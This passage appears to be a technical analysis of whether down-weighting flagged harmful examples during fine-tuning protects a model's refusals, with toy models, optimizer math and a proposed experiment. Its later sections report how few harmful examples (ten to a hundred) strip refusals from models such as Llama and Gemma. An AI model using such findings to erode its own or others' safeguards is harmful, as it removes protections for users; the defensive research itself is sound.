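Deleting examples had a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class, the trained networks favoured the other, and reducing that class's weight by the same factor did not correct this. The experiment did not involve refusals, but it directly compared deletion with fixed weights.

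### A classifier with two examples

A simple example shows why the effect of the weights fades with long training. Suppose a classifier chooses between refusing and complying, and has two training examples. One teaches it to refuse a request and has a weight of 1. The other teaches it to comply with a different harmful request and has a weight of $w$. The two requests share no features.

Let $z$ be the log-odds of an example's training answer, and $p=\sigma(z)$ its probability. With very small steps of gradient descent,

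$$\frac{dz}{dt} = w\,(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad z + e^{z} = z_0 + e^{z_0} + w\,t$$

Training time $t$ is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. The aligned model starts with a 98.2% probability of refusing either request, so $z_0$ is 4 for the refusal example and −4 for the harmful one.

| Training time | Refusal example: log-odds of refusing | Harmful example, $w=1$: log-odds of complying | Harmful example, $w=0.1$: log-odds of complying |
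|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | −4.00 (1.8%) | −4.00 (1.8%) |
| 5 | 4.09 | 0.01 (50%) | −3.51 (2.9%) |
| 50 | 4.64 | 3.74 (97.7%) | 0.01 (50%) |
| 500 | 6.31 | 6.19 (99.8%) | 3.74 (97.7%) |
| 5,000 | 8.53 | 8.51 (99.98%) | 6.19 (99.8%) |

The weight appears in the solution only as $w\,t$, so a weight of 0.1 makes learning take exactly ten times as long but does not prevent it. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) similarly proves that, in a simplified two-layer network, the time needed to learn a feature is inversely proportional to its effective weight.

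Once the classifier has learned both examples, a weight of 0.1 on one of them makes a nearly constant difference of about 2.3 to the log-odds, because the loss on a well-learned example with log-odds $z$ is roughly $e^{-z}$, and $0.1\,e^{-z}$ equals $e^{-(z+2.3)}$. This difference matters less as the log-odds grow, because the decision on a new request that resembles both examples depends on the ratio of the two log-odds. The ratio is 0.59 at time 500 and 0.73 at time 5,000, and it slowly approaches 1, the value that equal weights would give.

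Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) prove in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that when a linear classifier can separate its training data, training leads to the boundary with the largest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest examples, whatever the positive weights. The remaining difference from that boundary shrinks extremely slowly, as $1/\log t$ after $t$ training steps. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that a weight of 3 is equivalent to including an example three times, and extra copies don't move the boundary with the largest margin.

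Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extend the result to weights that change during training, as long as each one converges to a positive value. The theorems don't cover a weight of exactly zero. Removing an example therefore changes the final model, while giving it a small positive weight mainly changes how long training takes to converge.

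### Stopping early, penalties and conflicting answers

This table uses the same two-example classifier to show when a weight keeps its effect. The penalty is $\frac{\mu}{2}(z-z_0)^2$, which pulls the log-odds back towards their starting value. The last row adds a second copy of the harmful request, paired with a refusal at full weight.

| Training | Probability of complying, $w=1$ | Probability of complying, $w=0.1$ |
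|---|---|---|
| Stop at time 5 | 50% | 3% |
| Stop at time 500 | 99.8% | 98% |
| No time limit, strong penalty ($\mu=0.1$) | 57% | 5% |
| No time limit, weak penalty ($\mu=0.001$) | 99% | 93% |
| No time limit, conflicting refusal | 50% | 9% |

The weak penalty barely helps because the model can still fit the harmful example almost perfectly. Zhai and colleagues prove more generally that, in very wide networks, a penalty on parameter changes preserves the effect of the example weights only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. Byrd and Lipton found that an ordinary penalty on large parameters restored some of the effect, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not.

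A small weight keeps its effect, however, when the data contain conflicting answers to the same request. If a request is paired with a refusal at weight 1 and a harmful answer at weight $w$, no model can fit both perfectly, and the loss is lowest when the probability of complying is $w/(1+w)$. More training doesn't change this. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) shows that when the same text has several continuations in the training data, the log-odds between them settle at finite values set by their frequencies. Giving a continuation a weight of 0.1 acts like making it a tenth as frequent.

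But the conflict has to involve requests that the model can't tell apart. Byrd and Lipton gave 5% of their training images the wrong label, and the weights still had little effect because the network could memorise each image separately. Trusted refusals of other harmful requests may therefore not be enough in very long training. The KL penalty in STAR-DSS should last better because it opposes the harmful answer on the flagged request itself.

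### Which assumptions fail in fine-tuning

The theorems about weights losing their effect describe training that continues indefinitely, but developers usually stop after a few passes over the data. Many experiments on refusals use 20 passes, and the Bayesian Data Scheduler's weights still prevented about 100 harmful answers in 1,000 after that many. The proofs also mostly concern linear models or extremely wide networks, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that results for such networks may not apply to others.

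The starting point also differs. Fine-tuning begins with a model that already refuses, and the question is whether it loses those refusals before training stops. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) is closer to this case. It analyses a linear model trained from pretrained parameters for a fixed number of steps, with less weight on examples that the pretrained model predicts badly.

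However, a model can lose its refusals long before the weights stop having an effect. In the two-example classifier with a weight of 0.1, the harmful answer reaches a probability of 50% at time 50, while the weight still makes a large difference. Fine-tuning on the 2023 attack data broke Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals within six updates. If a weight of 0.1 made this take ten times as long, the refusals would last about 60 updates, and many fine-tuning runs have hundreds.

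### Adding up the dose

A simple measure of exposure is the number of harmful examples multiplied by their weight and the number of passes:

$$\text{dose} = N \times w \times E$$

One hundred harmful examples at full weight give a dose of 100 in one pass. At a weight of 0.1, they give the same dose over ten passes ($100 \times 0.1 \times 10 = 100$). Removal doesn't prevent this accumulation either, because the model still trains in every pass on the harmful examples that the classifier missed. If the classifier misses 30 harmful examples, they give a dose of 300 over ten passes at full weight.

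In the two-example classifier without a penalty, equal doses have exactly equal effects, but anything else that acts during training breaks this equality. With the strong penalty, a weight of 1 for a time of 5 gives a 33% probability of complying, while the same dose given as a weight of 0.1 for a time of 50 gives about 5%, because the penalty has ten times as long to pull the model back. Trusted refusals in the training data could help in a similar way.

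Longer training can also make the same dose more harmful. Ten passes over the harmful examples normally mean ten passes over the benign data too, and training on benign data can weaken refusals by itself. The dose may also grow if the method recalculates its weights during training. Nguyen and colleagues warn that drift towards unsafe behaviour raises the weights of harmful examples.

### What Adam does to small weights

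Most fine-tuning uses Adam or its variant AdamW, which complicates the calculation further. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient, $\hat m$, and one of the squared gradient, $\hat v$. The update is

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Multiplying the whole loss by 0.1 multiplies both $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ by 0.1, so the factor cancels. *Unit Scaling* (2023) gives a formal version of this result for $\epsilon=0$. A positive $\epsilon$ makes the cancellation approximate, as *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?* (2026) explains, but $\epsilon$ is normally tiny. Byrd and Lipton used $10^{-8}$.

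If all the training data are harmful, a uniform weight of 0.1 barely reduces their effect under Adam. Ten passes over 100 examples at that weight have nearly the same effect as 1,000 full-weight presentations, not 100.

Relative weights still matter when the training data is mixed. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports an experiment with three data sources whose losses had different scales. Adam cancelled the overall scale, but the source with the largest gradients still dominated training.

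Adam makes this adjustment separately for each parameter, so the effect of a weight depends on which data influence that parameter. The following example assumes constant gradients. Positive numbers mean a move towards complying, and steps are in units of the learning rate. SGD is plain gradient descent without Adam's rescaling.

| Parameter | Push from benign data | Push from harmful data | SGD step, $w=1$ | SGD step, $w=0.1$ | Adam step, $w=1$ | Adam step, $w=0.1$ |
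|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected only by harmful data | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.05 | +1 | +1 |
| Affected by both | −0.2 | +0.5 | +0.3 | −0.15 | +1 | −1 |

The lower weight reverses the direction of Adam's step for the shared parameter but does not change the step for the parameter that only harmful data affect. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) found a similar pattern in networks with a separate output layer for each task. Rescaling one task's loss changed the size of SGD's updates to that task's layer, but not the size of Adam's. Most parameters in a language model probably affect responses to both benign and harmful requests, so relative weights should keep much of their effect, though perhaps less than their nominal size suggests.

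### How little harmful data is enough

A small weight protects refusals only if it reduces the effective amount of harmful training below the level at which refusals fail, and that level can be very low. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri fine-tuned models with LoRA on ten synthetic harmful examples. Attack success rates on three sets of harmful requests then ranged from 67.5% to 74.0% for Gemma-2-9B and from 69.0% to 75.0% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

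Under the dose formula, 500 flagged examples would need a weight of 0.02 to contribute as much per pass as ten examples at full weight. At a weight of 0.1, they would contribute five times as much. The comparison is pessimistic for mixed data, because Asif and Amiri's ten examples had no benign data to dilute them.

The number of harmful examples needed to remove refusals also varies between models. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found this in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* when they trained six safety-trained models on between 5 and 100 such examples. With 100 examples, all six refused at most 6% of harmful requests, down from at least 91%.

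In their tests of a defence that freezes the lower layers, refusals failed abruptly. With 18 of its 32 layers frozen, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept its refusals after training on ten harmful examples but lost them after 25. After training on mixed data, the partly frozen model refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests when 5% of the examples were harmful, but only 8% to 14% when 15% were. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) found that after standard SFT, with no layers frozen, the share of harmful answers rose from 16.2% to 63.2% as the mixed user data grew from 1,000 to 2,500 examples, although the benign data and the number of updates presumably grew too.

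If refusals fail this abruptly, the benefit of a weight depends heavily on the starting dose. A tenfold cut from 50 to 5 could preserve most refusals, while the same cut from 5,000 to 500 might preserve none. A weight that works in one experiment may therefore fail on a larger dataset with the same harmful fraction.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A search found no experiment on refusals that varies only a fixed weight between 0 and 1, and none that compares graded weights with the same weights rounded to 0 or 1. Goel and colleagues came closest by testing a grid of fixed loss weights, but they changed the KL weight along with the SFT weight. The SOT ablation compared weighting with removal, but its harmful examples kept an average weight of 0.77.

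A decisive experiment would fine-tune one aligned model on task data with about 5% harmful examples. The task data should include benign examples that a guardrail tends to flag, such as medical or security questions, because partial weights are only worthwhile if some flagged data are useful. The guardrail would score every example once, before training. Six separate runs would each give all flagged examples the same weight, either 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. Another run would use the guardrail's graded scores as weights, and a final run would use those scores rounded to 0 or 1.

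No run should include a KL penalty or trusted refusals. Removed examples should stay in their batches with a weight of zero, so that every run has the same number of updates and the same normalising constant. The researchers would measure refusals and task performance after 1, 3, 10 and 30 passes, with both Adam and SGD, and repeat each run with several random seeds. Distinguishing an ASR of 5% from one of 8% would take roughly 1,000 test requests per run, about three times the size of HEx-PHI.

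If the damage depends on weight multiplied by the number of passes, runs with the same product should have similar ASRs. If small weights only delay the damage, the run at 0.1 should approach the full-weight run by the thirtieth pass, while the run at zero should show only the damage from benign data and missed examples. Partial weighting would be better than removal if some positive weight gave higher accuracy on the medical and security questions without raising the ASR. If the rounded scores did just as well as the graded ones, the benefit would come from the guardrail's choice of examples rather than from the fractional weights.
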